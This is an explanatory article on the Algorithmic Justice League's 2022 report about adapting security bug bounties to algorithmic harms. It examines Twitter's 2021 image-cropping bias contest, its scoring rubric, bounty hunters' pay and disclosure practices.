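# The Algorithmic Justice League's 2022 report "Bug Bounties for Algorithmic Harms?"

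## What is the report, and what security practice did it examine?

A bug bounty program is a standing offer or contest in which an organization rewards outsiders who report flaws in its systems. Software companies have used such programs for decades to find security holes. In January 2022 the Algorithmic Justice League, a US nonprofit that campaigns against bias and other harms in AI systems, published *Bug Bounties For Algorithmic Harms?* by Josh Kenway, Camille François, Sasha Costanza-Chock, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini, the computer scientist who founded the League in 2016. The report examines whether bounties could also help to find the harms that algorithms cause people, make them public, and provide redress, meaning a remedy for the people harmed rather than a repair to the system.

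*Bug Bounties for Algorithmic Harms?* concludes that bounties can help, but only as one mechanism among several, and only if the organization can act on the submissions it receives, pays fairly, welcomes people who are not programmers and allows some form of publication. François and Costanza-Chock (2022) presented the conclusions at a conference that February in a talk called *Neither Band-Aids nor Silver Bullets*.

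### The life of a security bug

The Mozilla Foundation, which makes the Firefox browser, opened a bounty program in August 2004 that paid $500 for each critical flaw. It announced the first awards a month later (Mozilla Foundation, 2004). In the announcement, one finder described auditing several parts of the source code and finding nothing before concentrating on the code for POP3, a protocol for fetching email from a server. One winner gave the money back to fund later bounties.

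Most programs follow much the same steps from discovery to payment. The finder writes a private report with enough detail for someone else to reproduce the flaw, usually including a working demonstration of the attack. Staff then triage incoming reports, which means checking that each flaw is real, covered by the program and not already reported, and ranking it by how much damage an attacker could do with it. Triage is a lot of work because most reports fail. At HackerOne, the largest company in the business, an estimated 50 to 70 percent are invalid.

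If the organization accepts the report, it pays the finder, typically more for a more severe flaw. A second person who finds the same flaw generally gets nothing, however long the search took. Ellis and Stevens describe this arrangement as piecework in *Bounty Everything*. Engineers write a patch, someone checks that it works, and users receive the update. Publication usually comes last. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder and the organization agree on when and how to publish, though some programs do not let the finder publish at all.

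Mozilla dealt with its finders directly, but many organizations now hire a bounty platform, a company such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd that runs programs for clients. The platform provides a portal for submitting reports, can take over triage, and passes on the client's payment at a rate the client sets.

A program also offers legal protection. Probing someone else's system without permission can break anti-hacking laws, even when the person means well. The current rules of Mozilla's *Security Bug Bounty Program* therefore include a safe harbor, a promise not to take legal action against anyone who makes a good-faith effort to follow the rules.

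### From Netscape to the Pentagon

Netscape, then the leading browser maker, announced its "Bugs Bounty" on October 10, 1995, for the test version of Navigator 2.0. It offered $1,000 in cash for a severe security flaw and a choice of Netscape merchandise for smaller bugs, the Associated Press reported in *Bag A Bad Bug For Bucks*. Few companies followed. Mozilla funded its 2004 program partly through donations, and more than 400 people contributed over $10,000 in the first weeks.

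Katie Moussouris, who later started Microsoft's bug bounty program, credits Google with reviving the practice in 2010. In her conference talk *Bug Bounty Evolution* (2022), she says Google offered nearly triple the rate that Mozilla had set. (The talk's abstract dates Mozilla's rate to the mid-1990s, but that was Netscape's program; the Mozilla Foundation did not exist until 2003.) Mozilla then raised its reward to $3,000, and Google again offered more.

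Microsoft took longer to persuade. *How digital bounty hunters search for software bugs—and money*, in Popular Science, reports that executives saw little reason to pay for bug reports because people were already sending the company 250,000 to 300,000 emails a year reporting bugs for free. Microsoft tried a prize contest in 2012 and launched its first bounty programs in 2013, with the largest rewards any software vendor then offered. HackerOne and Bugcrowd had both started up in 2012, so companies without Microsoft's resources could hire an outside firm to run a bounty program. In March 2016, the US Department of Defense announced Hack the Pentagon, the federal government's first bounty program. After that, according to Moussouris, everyone either ran a program or wanted to.

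Bounty payouts have kept growing. Google paid out $6.7 million in 2020 and more than $17 million, to 747 researchers, in 2025. But the practice the League proposed to borrow from had problems. By August 2022 Moussouris, for years one of its main advocates, was arguing that bounties had produced neither the security gains nor the good incomes their supporters had hoped for.

### What an algorithmic harm is

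An algorithmic harm is an injury or disadvantage to people, including discrimination, that arises from the design or use of an automated system. For example, the city of Rotterdam used an algorithm to predict which welfare recipients were committing fraud. According to *The Current State of AI Bias Bounties* (Kucenko, Dennler and He, 2025), biased training data led the system to direct investigators especially toward young single mothers with limited Dutch, and the city wrongly lowered some people's benefits.

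The harm in Rotterdam came from the data, the model and the officials who acted on its predictions. Nobody broke into the system, and the software may well have run as its builders intended. Researchers call such problems sociotechnical, meaning that they arise from a technology together with the people, institutions and setting in which it is used. A mother who lost part of her benefits might not have known that an algorithm had played any role, and would have had a hard time proving it, whereas a security researcher can demonstrate a flaw with a reproducible exploit.

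### Where the idea came from

Two people proposed bounties for such problems in 2018, for rather different reasons.

In *We Need Bug Bounties for Bad Algorithms*, Amit Elazari Bar On, then a doctoral candidate in law at Berkeley, began with the legal danger to researchers. Auditing an algorithm from outside often requires setting up fake accounts or collecting data from a website in bulk, which exposes researchers to threats under US anti-hacking law. Security researchers had faced the same law, but companies had solved much of the problem by contract, inviting the research and paying for it instead of suing. Elazari Bar On wanted a similar market for "bias bugs", open to ordinary users as well as specialists, and presented the idea in an August 2018 talk, *The Algorithmic Bug Bounty*.

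Elazari Bar On acknowledged that the proposal's weak point was the companies' motive. A data breach can cost a company a fortune, but a biased algorithm usually does not. It would take years, and changes in the law, before the two cost similar amounts. The proposal was attractive because it could work under existing law, but it still needed new law to give companies a reason to take part. In the meantime, programs might start without payment or with a few invited researchers.

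In *Bias Bounty Programs as a Method of Combatting Bias in AI* (2018), JB Rubinovitz noted that people who find bias get nothing for it. Typically, a company releases a biased system, someone notices, the press covers it, and those affected might get an apology and might get a fix. Big companies could accept reports of bias through the staff and procedures they already had for security bounties, for which average companies on HackerOne paid $100 to $1,000. Rubinovitz expected many false reports but thought that companies whose business is ranking and filtering content could handle them. Companies could adopt bias bounties voluntarily, or governments could require them, most easily for software that governments use themselves.

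Rubinovitz assumed that each company would decide what counts as bias, based on the values it wants to be known for. That makes it easier to persuade a company to run a program, but it also lets the organization under scrutiny set the standard. A city that trusted its fraud model probably wouldn't write a definition that would have caught the problem in Rotterdam.

The idea reached a wider audience in April 2020 through *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage et al., 2020), a report on how AI developers could back up their claims. The report, whose 59 authors included Rubinovitz, recommended that developers pilot bounties for bias and safety problems. Brundage and colleagues argued that outsiders had too little incentive to look for such problems and no formal process for reporting them, so the job fell to journalists and civil society groups. They left open how much to pay for problems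 of different severity, how to judge submissions, how to disclose problems promptly, and how to avoid rewarding the wrong work.

They also thought the analogy with security was imperfect. In some cases, they suggested, a developer should pay for a report even when no fix is expected, because users benefit from accurate documentation of a system's limits. They warned that a bounty could not prove that a system was fair, since some problems are hard to find and too few people might be looking.

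### The CRASH project

By then the League already had its own project. Buolamwini and François had met in 2019 at the Rockefeller Foundation's conference center in Bellagio, Italy. François, who came from information security, recalls in the Foundation's *A Call for Centering Focus on People Harmed By AI* that the idea of applying bug bounties to algorithmic harms "emerged naturally" from their conversations in the library. A grant from the Rockefeller Foundation (2020) went toward an "Algorithmic Vulnerability Bounty", a platform where individuals and companies could identify and address harms.

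The League soon renamed the project Community Reporting of Algorithmic System Harms, or CRASH, and broadened its aims. The project page, *Help Prevent, Report, and Redress Algorithmic Harms*, lists bounties as one possible tool alongside audits, education and coordinated disclosure of bias. Its examples include a teacher who loses a job over a low score from an automated assessment, and a Black man whom police arrest at home after a false face match. Fixing the software would not meet either person's main need. The League wanted to route each report to whoever could help, perhaps a lawyer, a journalist or a community organizer.

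In March 2021, Raji told an audience that the research's first problem had been to define algorithmic harm, as Biometric Update reported in *Use bug bounty to tackle biometric algorithm bias*. Raji also pointed out that the people biased systems hurt are typically not the paying customers, and expected companies to cooperate only under regulation or extreme public pressure. Avin, Belfield and colleagues were more hopeful. Their December 2021 paper *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI*, an update of the 59-author report, cited CRASH as the project exploring how bounties could help with a broad range of AI harms.

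The 2022 report appears to be CRASH's main product. The project page still describes the systems for reporting and redress as future work, and the platform described in the 2020 grant does not seem to have opened. The Algorithmic Justice League collects accounts of AI harms through a general web form to support its advocacy, and since 2023 it has gathered travelers' experiences of facial recognition at US airports, but neither effort is a bounty program.

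### How the authors worked and what they found

Kenway and colleagues interviewed practitioners, including HackerOne's chief executive and chief technology officer and the security researchers who ran Hack the Pentagon. They also reviewed the literature, studied past and present ways of disclosing security flaws, and wrote a case study of Twitter's 2021 bias bounty. According to AIhub's *Bug bounties for algorithmic harms?* (2022), they considered three possible benefits: a community of researchers, better methods and resources for a young field, and more transparency and accountability from companies.

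Research like this is well suited to describing how bounty programs run, which choices their organizers face and where experienced people think things have gone wrong. It can't establish whether a bounty uncovers more harms than an audit or a complaints office would, or gets more of them fixed. That would require a comparison, and there were almost no bias bounties (programs that reward reports of unfair or discriminatory behavior in an AI system) to compare, since Twitter's was the first. The interviews with HackerOne's executives are unlikely to have tilted the conclusions in the industry's favor, even though HackerOne sells bounty programs, because the report is sharply critical of the platforms.

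Kenway and colleagues sum up their work in five findings:

1. A few organizations have begun to extend bounties to sociotechnical problems, in no structured way and without clear best practices, and the trend will probably accelerate.
2. A bounty is only one tool in the life of a product, and it is of little use to an organization that cannot assess reports of harm and act on them.
3. Platforms have helped communities of security researchers to form, and people who study algorithmic harms need similar resources, without a culture that shuts out those from outside computer science.
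4. A handful of platforms dominate a market that resembles outsourcing, so bounties for algorithmic harms will need serious effort to recruit diverse participants and pay them fairly.
5. Independent and adversarial researchers need much stronger protection than they have, in a system that usually lets the target organization keep a finding secret.

Several companies' programs had already moved beyond security. Facebook and Google paid for reports of data abuse, such as an app that collects users' information against the rules. Rockstar Games, the maker of *Grand Theft Auto*, paid for evidence of systematic errors in the algorithms that flag players as cheats. Corellium, which sells virtual phones for security testing, supported research into whether mobile software protected privacy as well as its vendors claimed. Twitter asked outsiders to look for bias in the algorithm that cropped users'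 photos.

These programs are weaker precedents than they first appear. The data-abuse programs normally targeted misconduct by outside developers, and Corellium directed researchers at other companies' software. Only Rockstar and Twitter invited people to show that the company's own algorithm was treating its users wrongly. Rockstar's case resembles Rotterdam's in that an automated system casts suspicion on innocent people. But players generally know whether they cheated, and they notice when a game locks them out, so the error is far easier to spot than a skewed fraud score in a city office. Twitter's users could not be as sure why a photo was cropped the way it was. Twitter's contest is the one that Kenway and colleagues examined in detail.

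## How would a bounty for algorithmic harms be designed, and how did Twitter's compare?

Kenway and colleagues treat a bounty program as a set of separate choices, which they call design levers. Kucenko and colleagues reproduce the full set in their survey of bias bounties. Every option has a cost:

| Lever | Options | Trade-off |
|---|---|---|
| Target entities | Voluntary (only organizations that agreed to receive reports) or adversarial (others too) | A willing organization offers legal cover and someone to read the report, but those with the most to hide can stay out. Adversarial research reaches them, at the researcher's legal risk. |
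| Compensation | Non-monetary rewards, bounties, temporary contracts or employment | Bounties pay only for results, and usually nothing for a flaw already known. Contracts and salaries pay for the search itself but reach fewer people. |
| Disclosure | Delayed full disclosure (finders may publish after a set period without approval), coordinated disclosure or non-disclosure | A publication date puts pressure on the organization to act. Secrecy attracts cautious companies but leaves the people affected uninformed. |
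| Participation | Public or invite-only | Open entry brings in more kinds of experience and more invalid reports. With invitations, the organization picks its own critics. |
| Management | By a bounty platform, by the organization itself or mixed | Platforms supply expertise, payment systems and mediation, but the organizations under test are their customers. |
| Duration | Ongoing or time-limited | A contest caps the cost and attracts attention. It misses harms that appear after it closes. |
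| Scope | From constrained to expansive | Judges can compare entries more easily in a narrow program, which may leave out the systems that matter most. |
| Access | From "closed box" (only what the public can see) to "open box" (extra access, such as source code) | More access allows deeper tests, but it can expose secrets, and it mostly helps people who can program. |

The design choices affect one another. For example, a program open to the public can still attract entries mainly from programmers if every entry must include working code.

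Kenway and colleagues settle some of these choices in their recommendations. They call for some form of publication, which rules out non-disclosure. They recommend that organizers recruit community advocates as well as researchers, and make good teaching materials and tools available to both. An organization also needs what the Algorithmic Justice League calls "digestive systems" for the reports it receives. Organizers should also share how they designed and ran a program, so that others can improve on it.

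### How Twitter set up its contest

Twitter's contest began with a complaint from users about how the company cropped photos. Since January 2018 it had used a saliency model, which predicts the part of a picture people will look at first. Developers train such models on recordings of people's eye movements, so the models can pick up the viewers' biases. In September 2020 Colin Madland, a PhD student, posted that the cropping tool favored his white face over a Black colleague's. Many other users ran their own tests over the following weekend, according to Tech Brew's *Behind the scenes* (2021).

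Twitter's machine learning ethics team, known as META (unrelated to Facebook's parent company), investigated for four months and found that the model tended to favor women over men and white people over Black people. In May 2021 Twitter published the results and the code, and began showing standard-sized photos uncropped on phones. Kyra Yee, one of the researchers, thought the study was too narrow, partly because it reduced race to Black and white.

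Rumman Chowdhury, who led the team, had thought of a bias contest three years earlier at DEF CON, a large hacker conference. The team had about four weeks to organize one for the 2021 conference and had to satisfy Twitter's legal, security and marketing departments. The code was already public, which eased worries about trade secrets.

Twitter accepted entries from July 30 to August 6, 2021, from anyone with a HackerOne account. The program was voluntary, since Twitter had agreed to the scrutiny. It was also public, time-limited and narrow, covering a single algorithm. Management was mixed. HackerOne collected the entries and paid the prizes, while Twitter's staff and four judges did the grading. One of the judges, Peiter Zatko, was Twitter's head of security.

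Twitter chose the more open options for access and disclosure. It gave entrants the model and the code that turned the model's predictions into crops. Entrants could publish their findings after a set period without Twitter's approval.

Twitter's bounty had five prizes totaling $7,000, according to Tech Brew's *Twitter just led the first-ever "bug bounty" for AI bias* (2021): $3,500 for first place, $1,000 for second, $500 for third, and $1,000 each for the most innovative and most generalizable entries.

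Each entry had to explain in writing why the harm mattered, include code and data that let the judges reproduce it, and go well beyond the findings of Twitter's own study. Entrants had only a week to do this. Verő, in *The Rich the Poor and the Attractive*, tested whether the model treated photos from rich and poor households differently, but had time to cover only 31 of the 1,046 topics in the photo collection. The model tended to pick the cheaper of two rooms but the more expensive of two household objects, perhaps because it responds to clutter, shiny surfaces and logos. Verő called the findings promising but preliminary.

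The judging was rushed too. Eight entries had arrived by the time Jutta Williams, the team's product lead, fell asleep on the last evening. By morning there were about four times as many, and the team had less than 48 hours to read and grade them.

### How the scoring worked

Chowdhury told Tech Brew that the scoring rubric was the hardest part. Researchers had classified algorithmic harms, but the team found very little work that itemized them and put a value on each. Yee pointed out that in a security bounty, someone either can break in or can't, whereas people disagree about what is harmful or fair.

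The rubric first separated unintentional harms, which arise from ordinary photos, from intentional ones, which require someone to doctor an image. Unintentional harms earned more points. The type of harm then set a base score. According to Verő, an unintentional harm earned 20 points for stereotyping or under-representation, 15 for erasure and 8 for damage to reputation.

The multipliers covered the damage done, the number of users affected, the likelihood of the harm (or, for intentional harms, how easily someone could cause it), the strength of the justification, the clarity of the demonstration, and creativity. Entrants added the multipliers together and multiplied the base score by the sum. Verő claimed 63 base points and multipliers totaling 6.3, for a score of 396.9, and hoped for a little extra for creativity.

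Sasha Costanza-Chock, who co-wrote the League report, praised parts of this system to Tech Brew. Entrants could earn more by explaining how a bias would harm communities in practice and by looking at more than one marginalized group. But Costanza-Chock objected to the multiplier for the number of users affected, because the worst harms often fall on small groups, such as trans people, and the multiplier encouraged researchers to focus on larger ones.

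For example, suppose one entry demonstrates a severe harm to a small group and another demonstrates a mild harm to all users, and both harms are of a type worth 20 base points. The values are ones that entrants gave themselves, except for the two marked "invented."

| | Severe harm, small group | Mild harm, all users |
|---|---|---|
| Base score | 20 | 20 |
| Damage | 1.4 (invented) | 1.2 |
| Users affected | 1.0 (invented) | 1.3 |
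| Likelihood | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Justification | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Clarity | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Sum of multipliers | 6.2 | 6.3 |
| Score | 124 | 126 |

The mild harm scores two points higher. Without the row for users affected, the severe harm would score higher, 104 to 100. So Costanza-Chock is right about the direction of the effect, but it is small in this example because Twitter added the multipliers. If Twitter had multiplied them instead, the mild harm would have scored about 11 percent higher than the severe one.

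A different ambiguity, whether to add up the points for several types of harm, affected scores far more. Verő argued that the income bias caused four types of harm and added up the base points for all four. *Language bias in an image cropping algorithm*, by another entrant, mattjdavis, showed that the model usually preferred words in the Latin alphabet to words in other scripts. Mattjdavis identified two possible types of harm but scored them as alternatives, which gave either 93 or 124 points. The two entrants' multipliers were almost identical, yet Verő's total was more than three times as high.

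This supports a complaint by Kenway and colleagues, who wanted clear definitions of the rubric's terms and a better justification for its weights. They also criticized Twitter for not publishing the winners' scores. The entrants' own grades were only suggestions, so without the judges' scores, anyone who wanted to reuse the rubric would have to guess how the judges counted an entry that fitted several types of harm.

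Entrants also had to guess how many people a harm affected, which Twitter was in a much better position to know. Verő assumed that the income bias could affect all users and occurred daily.

### What the entrants found

Bogdan Kulynych, a graduate student at EPFL, a technical university in Switzerland, won first prize. He used an image generator to produce lifelike portraits that varied in traits such as age, weight and skin color, then checked which ones the cropping model favored. The Next Web (2021) reported that it favored people who looked slim and young, with light or warm-toned, smooth skin and stereotypically feminine features.

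The company HALT AI came second. It found that the model almost never picked a person with white hair as the most important person in a group photo. Engadget's *Twitter's AI bounty program reveals bias toward young, pretty white people* adds that the model cropped out people with disabilities. Roya Pakzad, a technology and human rights researcher, won third prize. She compared memes in English and in Arabic script and found that the model was more likely to feature the English text.

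Hi-Network's *Twitter algorithmic bias bounty challenge unveils age, language and skin tone issues* describes the other two prizes. One entry showed that the model preferred emojis with lighter skin, and the other showed that a user could avoid the automatic crop by adding padding around an image. Entries that won no cash prize covered veterans, religious groups and other communities.

In one week, about 30 entries revealed kinds of bias that Twitter had not looked for in its four-month study. This is good evidence that outsiders widen the search for bias, but weaker evidence for bounties in particular. Twitter had published the code in May, so anyone could have run these tests before the contest added prizes, a deadline and an audience.

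The multiplier for users affected also doesn't seem to have dominated the judging, since an entry about older and disabled people came second. Members of the organizing team felt strongly about several entries that had scored too low to win, so they created an honorable mention category on the spot.

Entry was less open in practice than the rules suggest. The winners were HALT AI, Pakzad (who is also an electrical engineer), a computer science student, a machine learning engineer and one anonymous person, though the organizers said some entrants had no machine learning expertise.

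### Was it a useful precedent?

Kenway and colleagues saw "potentially wide-reaching value" in the contest but, apart from the scoring, had three main complaints. Twitter cited no earlier work on adapting security bounty practices. It gave no reward or recognition to the people who had first raised the problem. And it picked a target that carried little risk, because users had already exposed the bias, Twitter's researchers had confirmed it in print, the code was public, and the company had partly withdrawn the tool.

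The cautious choice of target has some merit. In Tech Monitor's *Could bias bounty competitions tackle AI discrimination?*, Andrew Cormack of Jisc, which provides digital services to British universities, advises organizations to finish internal and third-party checks before opening a bounty. Twitter had at least done the internal checks. But a company can test a system thoroughly without starting to retire it, and a bias report matters most while the system is in full use.

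Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit that scrutinizes automated systems, called the cropping tool a "relatively unimportant algorithm". The systems that rank Twitter's timeline and target its ads affect people more, but Twitter kept those closed. Kayser-Bril also pointed out that about 25 entrants got nothing, and blamed the low prizes on the weak incentives that Elazari Bar On and Raji had described.

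Paola Lopez, a mathematician who studies bias in algorithms, went further, arguing that the contest let Twitter claim to be transparent without giving meaningful access. Entrants could feed in images and get back heat maps, scores and crops, but she said they gained no real insight into how the tool worked. This seems a little harsh, since Twitter supplied the model itself and nobody can easily tell why a neural network scores one face above another. Lopez acknowledged in a later interview, the Weizenbaum Institute's *Paola Lopez* (2023), that machine learning tools are opaque to some extent.

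Lopez's objection about pay is stronger. Twitter received work from people all over the world, and everyone who didn't win one of the five prizes did that work for free. Lopez did credit the ethics team with doing what it could within the company's limits.

The organizers had wanted to fix this problem. Chowdhury told Tech Brew that when people investigate a company's systems on their own initiative, the company is "essentially getting free labor". The contest paid five entrants, but it did not pay most of the others, or Madland and the users whose tests had led to it.

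Camille François, who also co-wrote the League's report, defended the contest for a different reason. Companies hesitate to invite bias reports because they fear the publicity, and the coverage of Twitter was harsh. *Twitter’s racist algorithm is also ageist, ableist and Islamaphobic, researchers find* (Collier, 2021) reported that the model had learned to ignore people with white or gray hair, people in headscarves and people who used wheelchairs. Twitter came through without obvious damage, and François told McGirt and Vanian (2022), in *A strategy to minimize bias in A.I. that any company can use*, "Twitter did it, Twitter's fine".

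That is a fair reply to companies afraid of a bad headline. It should not reassure a company whose algorithm is secret and central to its business, because Twitter's code was already public and Twitter was phasing the tool out. When Kucenko and colleagues searched in November 2024, they could find no other company that had run a bias bounty on its own AI tool.

Chowdhury told Platformer in *How Twitter got research right* that the bounty had helped Twitter build a system for collecting public feedback and acting on it. Twitter's official position was more modest. Hi-Network reports that, according to a spokesperson, Twitter wasn't using the contest to look for further product fixes. It wanted to bring together a community, reward it and learn about possible harms, with the lessons informing other teams.

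The contest succeeded by that standard but fell short of the League's, because it was never meant to provide redress. An older user whom the model had cropped out of group photos for three years got no remedy from the contest, though Twitter had already begun to drop the automatic crop. That may be enough for a photo preview, but it would not be in a case like Rotterdam's, where people lost income.

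Twitter had announced the contest as a one-off. Chowdhury hoped to turn it into an ongoing program, which would have taken a lot of investment, but Twitter never held another public bias bounty. The company disbanded the ethics team around the time Elon Musk took over in late 2022. Some of the organizers continued the format through a nonprofit, Bias Buccaneers.

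## Who does the work in a bounty program, and who controls the findings?

About 25 entrants in Twitter's contest worked for nothing, as Paola Lopez complained, and bounty programs usually involve unpaid work. Kenway and colleagues describe much of the search for security flaws as outsourcing, with pay that ranges from "nothing to uncertain to incomplete". Because bounties pay only for results, hunters earn nothing for fruitless searches, rejected reports or duplicates.

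### What hunters earn and what they want

Ellis and Stevens made much the same criticism in January 2022, the month the League's report came out. They drew on more than 40 interviews with bounty workers and security experts, according to the Saltzman Institute's *Debugging Bug Bounties* (2022), which announced a joint launch of the two reports. The workers told them that bounty programs seemed willing to take on a diverse workforce, but without the job security and access that regular security staff have. Ellis and Stevens also worried that a company has less reason to finish its code before releasing it if cheap outside labor is always available to find the flaws.

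Interviews can show what insecure work is like, but not how heavily the insecurity weighs against the attractions of the work. Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) tried to measure that in *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits*. Their co-author Amit Elazari had proposed bounties for biased algorithms in 2018. The team first asked 56 hunters to list everything that affected their choices, and reduced the answers to 54 factors. Then 159 hunters rated each factor. Finally, the researchers interviewed 24 hunters for an average of 43 minutes.

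They converted the ratings into a "worth" score, π, for each factor. The chance that a hunter rates factor *j* above factor *k* is π*ⱼ* / (π*ⱼ* + π*ₖ*). Among the benefits of bounty work, money scored 0.191, learning 0.170, enjoyment 0.140, legal safe harbor 0.118, flexibility 0.095 and reputation 0.048. Non-cash rewards such as merchandise came last at 0.013. Under this model, a hunter has a 53 percent chance of rating money above learning and a 94 percent chance of rating it above non-cash rewards.

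The hunters' biggest complaints were slow or missing replies (0.130) and disappointing decisions, such as a lower reward than they expected (0.120). Duplicates scored 0.078, and stress and uncertainty scored 0.062. This differs somewhat from Ellis and Stevens's account, since hunters seem to mind how companies treat them more than they mind piecework itself. The two are hard to separate, though, because a hunter waiting for a reply is usually also waiting for money. Akgul and colleagues acknowledge that they probably missed people who wanted to do bounty work but never managed to start.

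Few of the hunters could live on bounties in a rich country. Of the 115 people in the larger survey who gave their yearly income from bounties, 90 earned less than $30,000 and 12 earned $75,000 or more. More than half of the respondents spent under ten hours a week hunting, so some of the low earners were doing it as a hobby. But five interviewees said the uncertain income kept them from hunting full time. One thought earning over $150,000 was possible but wouldn't depend on it without savings, because the money arrived so irregularly.

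The large rewards that make the news are rare. Popular Science mentions a $2 million payment by the blockchain company Polygon, but reports that most bounties are closer to $200 than $2,000. Trail of Bits' *On Bounties and Boffins* (2019) discusses *Fixing a Hole*, a study of the bounty labor market by Ellis, Moussouris and others. HackerOne boasted of more than 300,000 sign-ups, but many accounts were dormant or belonged to people who had never found a bug. A small elite did most of the work and collected most of the money.

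Bounty markets reward frequent winners. That may be tolerable in security, where a skilled hunter can apply the same techniques to one company after another. It would be a bigger problem for algorithmic harms, because someone who knows how a welfare office treats migrants may have one important thing to report and never enter a bounty again.

### The work inside the company

Plantin and Hurel (2025), in *The platformization of cybersecurity*, interviewed 13 people who managed bounty programs at 10 companies. Even with a platform's help, the managers had to attract good hunters, handle many poor reports, find whoever inside the company was responsible for the flawed product, and negotiate with the hunter over publication.

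Outsiders rarely see the third of these jobs, and it can be the most awkward. One manager reported an unprotected internal document to a colleague, who replied that it didn't matter because "people don't have the link". Engineers insisted that a bug was someone else's responsibility. Another manager compared these conversations to telling people they have an ugly baby. At one company, security staff had to fight to get developers to accept a 90-day deadline for fixing bugs.

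This is what the League's "digestive systems" involve in practice, and bias reports would probably be harder to process than security reports. A developer can check a security report by running the exploit, but may accept every number in a bias report and still deny that the result is unfair. In the Rotterdam case, it also isn't clear who should have received the report.

Most of the managers enjoyed dealing with hackers and did not want the platforms to do more. But the sample is small, and Plantin and Hurel found some of the managers through customer testimonials on the platforms' websites, so it may overrepresent satisfied clients. Managers can also misjudge what hunters want. One was convinced that they would rather have a $20 hoodie than a $50 gift card, though merchandise came last in the hunters' own ratings.

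### Who decides what the public learns

Kenway and colleagues' second criticism is that the platforms tend to favor the companies that pay them, for example when deciding whether a report may become public.

Hunters have mixed views of the platforms as mediators. A hunter can ask a platform to mediate a dispute, but the platform generally can't overrule its client. Of the people Akgul and colleagues interviewed, eight described mediation negatively and five positively, and four thought the platforms favored the companies that pay them. These interviews only modestly support the League's claim, because people who lose a dispute often suspect the mediator of bias, but the platforms' commercial incentive to favor their clients is clear without them.

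Secrecy also makes the labor problem worse. Five interviewees suspected companies of tricking hunters to avoid paying them. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *Legal Restrictions on Vulnerability Disclosure* (2025) points out that hunters who have signed non-disclosure agreements can't compare notes. If a company rejects a report as a duplicate, the hunter has no easy way to check whether it is one.

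Some companies have used bounties to buy researchers' silence. Schneier on Security's *Bug Bounty Programs Are Being Used to Buy Silence* quotes an investigation by CSO, a security trade magazine, in which Moussouris and other experts called the practice a "perversion". In one of CSO's examples, reproduced on the blog dotat.at, Jonathan Leitschuh found a serious flaw in the video-calling program Zoom that affected millions of Mac users. Zoom offered him a bounty through Bugcrowd if he signed a non-disclosure agreement. He refused the money and gave Zoom 90 days to fix the flaw. Zoom missed the deadline, so he published the details, and the company fixed the flaw after a wave of bad press.

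In November 2016, while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating Uber's security, hackers told the company that they had stolen records on about 57 million users and demanded a ransom. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Chief Security Officer Of Uber Convicted Of Federal Charges*, Joseph Sullivan, the security chief, arranged to pay them $100,000 in bitcoin. In return, they signed agreements promising silence and falsely stating that they had taken no data. ASIS International reports that Sullivan disguised the payment as a bug bounty, although Uber's program had a nominal cap of $10,000. A jury convicted him in 2022 of obstructing the Commission and concealing a felony. An appeals court later upheld his conviction, according to The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*.

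In a Belfer Center talk announced as *Catch-and-Kill*, Ryan Ellis, co-author of *Bounty Everything*, uses the Uber case to argue that bounties can undermine public security. But Uber was paying off extortionists, so the case is weak evidence about how companies treat honest finders. Zoom's offer to Leitschuh is more relevant because nobody had stolen anything, and if Leitschuh had signed, Zoom could have left its users exposed without public pressure to act.

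There is still a good case for keeping a flaw confidential until users are safe from it. One manager told Plantin and Hurel that publishing too early would expose the company's customers to attack. The company warns customers first, gives them 90 days to protect themselves, and sometimes asks the finder for two more weeks. Alex Rice, HackerOne's co-founder, has defended private programs by citing clients' legal, regulatory and risk-management concerns, according to G5 Cybersecurity's *Bug bounty platforms buy researcher silence, violate labor laws, critics say*.

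The manager's argument justifies a delay but not permanent silence. Schneier on Security argues that coordinated disclosure remains a good idea only as long as the finder can threaten to publish everything. Many hunters therefore say in their first message that they will publish in 90 days. Most people in private programs have signed away the right to do this. binreaper's *The Disclosure Gap* (2026), a blog post comparing five platforms' rules, concludes that on most of them the finder must stay silent even if the company never fixes the flaw.

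Even the case for delaying disclosure is often weaker for algorithmic harms. If a fraud model singles out young mothers, they could use that finding to appeal, and attackers couldn't do much with it. A detailed account of how the model scores people might help actual fraudsters, but a fixed waiting period like Twitter's would be enough in most such cases.

### What the League would change

Research on security bounties gives some idea of what the League's recommendations on pay, recruitment, publication and legal protection would take in practice.

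Fair pay probably means paying for some of the searching. Seven of the hunters Akgul and colleagues interviewed thought rewards should reflect effort as well as results. Some companies already do a little of this. One manager in Plantin and Hurel's study pays a bonus for a careful report even if it is a duplicate. Akgul and colleagues suggest that platforms could insure hunters against clients who reject the outcome of mediation, or even take over the final decision on payment. Paying for effort makes particular sense for bias, because an ordinary bounty pays nothing for a careful test that finds a system treats a group fairly, even though that result is useful.

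The same study shows the recruitment problem. In the larger survey, 147 of the 159 hunters were men and 124 were under 30. All 24 interviewees were men. An organizer who opened a bias bounty only to existing hunters would miss a lot of relevant experience. Kenway and colleagues therefore warn against ranking technical skill above everything else, and against "techno-solutionism", the habit of treating social problems as technical ones.

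"Bug Bounties for Algorithmic Harms?" also calls for good learning materials for newcomers. In the survey, hunters gave the platforms' training materials a usefulness score of 0.047, compared with 0.137 for access to other people's published reports, and 18 of the 24 interviewees learned from such reports. A public archive of bias reports, showing how each person found and demonstrated the problem, might therefore help a beginner more than a course would.

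The market is unlikely to produce that archive by itself. When hunters choose a program, whether it allows publication scores just 0.027 as a factor, against 0.156 for scope. They like reading other people's reports, but they don't avoid companies that forbid publication. A hunter who turns down such a company loses a possible payment without changing the policy. This is a good argument for the League's position that publication should be guaranteed, rather than left for each hunter to negotiate.

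Legal protection is harder to provide through a bounty. Sixteen interviewees thought it risky to join a program without a safe harbor, and six would not consider joining one. But a company's safe harbor covers only the research it has invited. Someone investigating an unwilling company needs protection in law, and Akgul and colleagues support proposals to protect all good-faith security researchers. The League's proposal would also have to cover people who test for discrimination, whose work may not involve security flaws.

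### Should the affected community own the bounty?

All these changes could leave the company in charge. Dennler, Ovalle and colleagues reject that arrangement in *Bound by the Bounty* (2023). They belong to Queer in AI, an organization of queer researchers. Some of them had entered Twitter's contest and thought its rubric failed to capture common harms to queer people. At a 2022 conference on fairness in computing, they held two three-hour sessions in which nine teams of about three to five people criticized and redesigned bias bounties.

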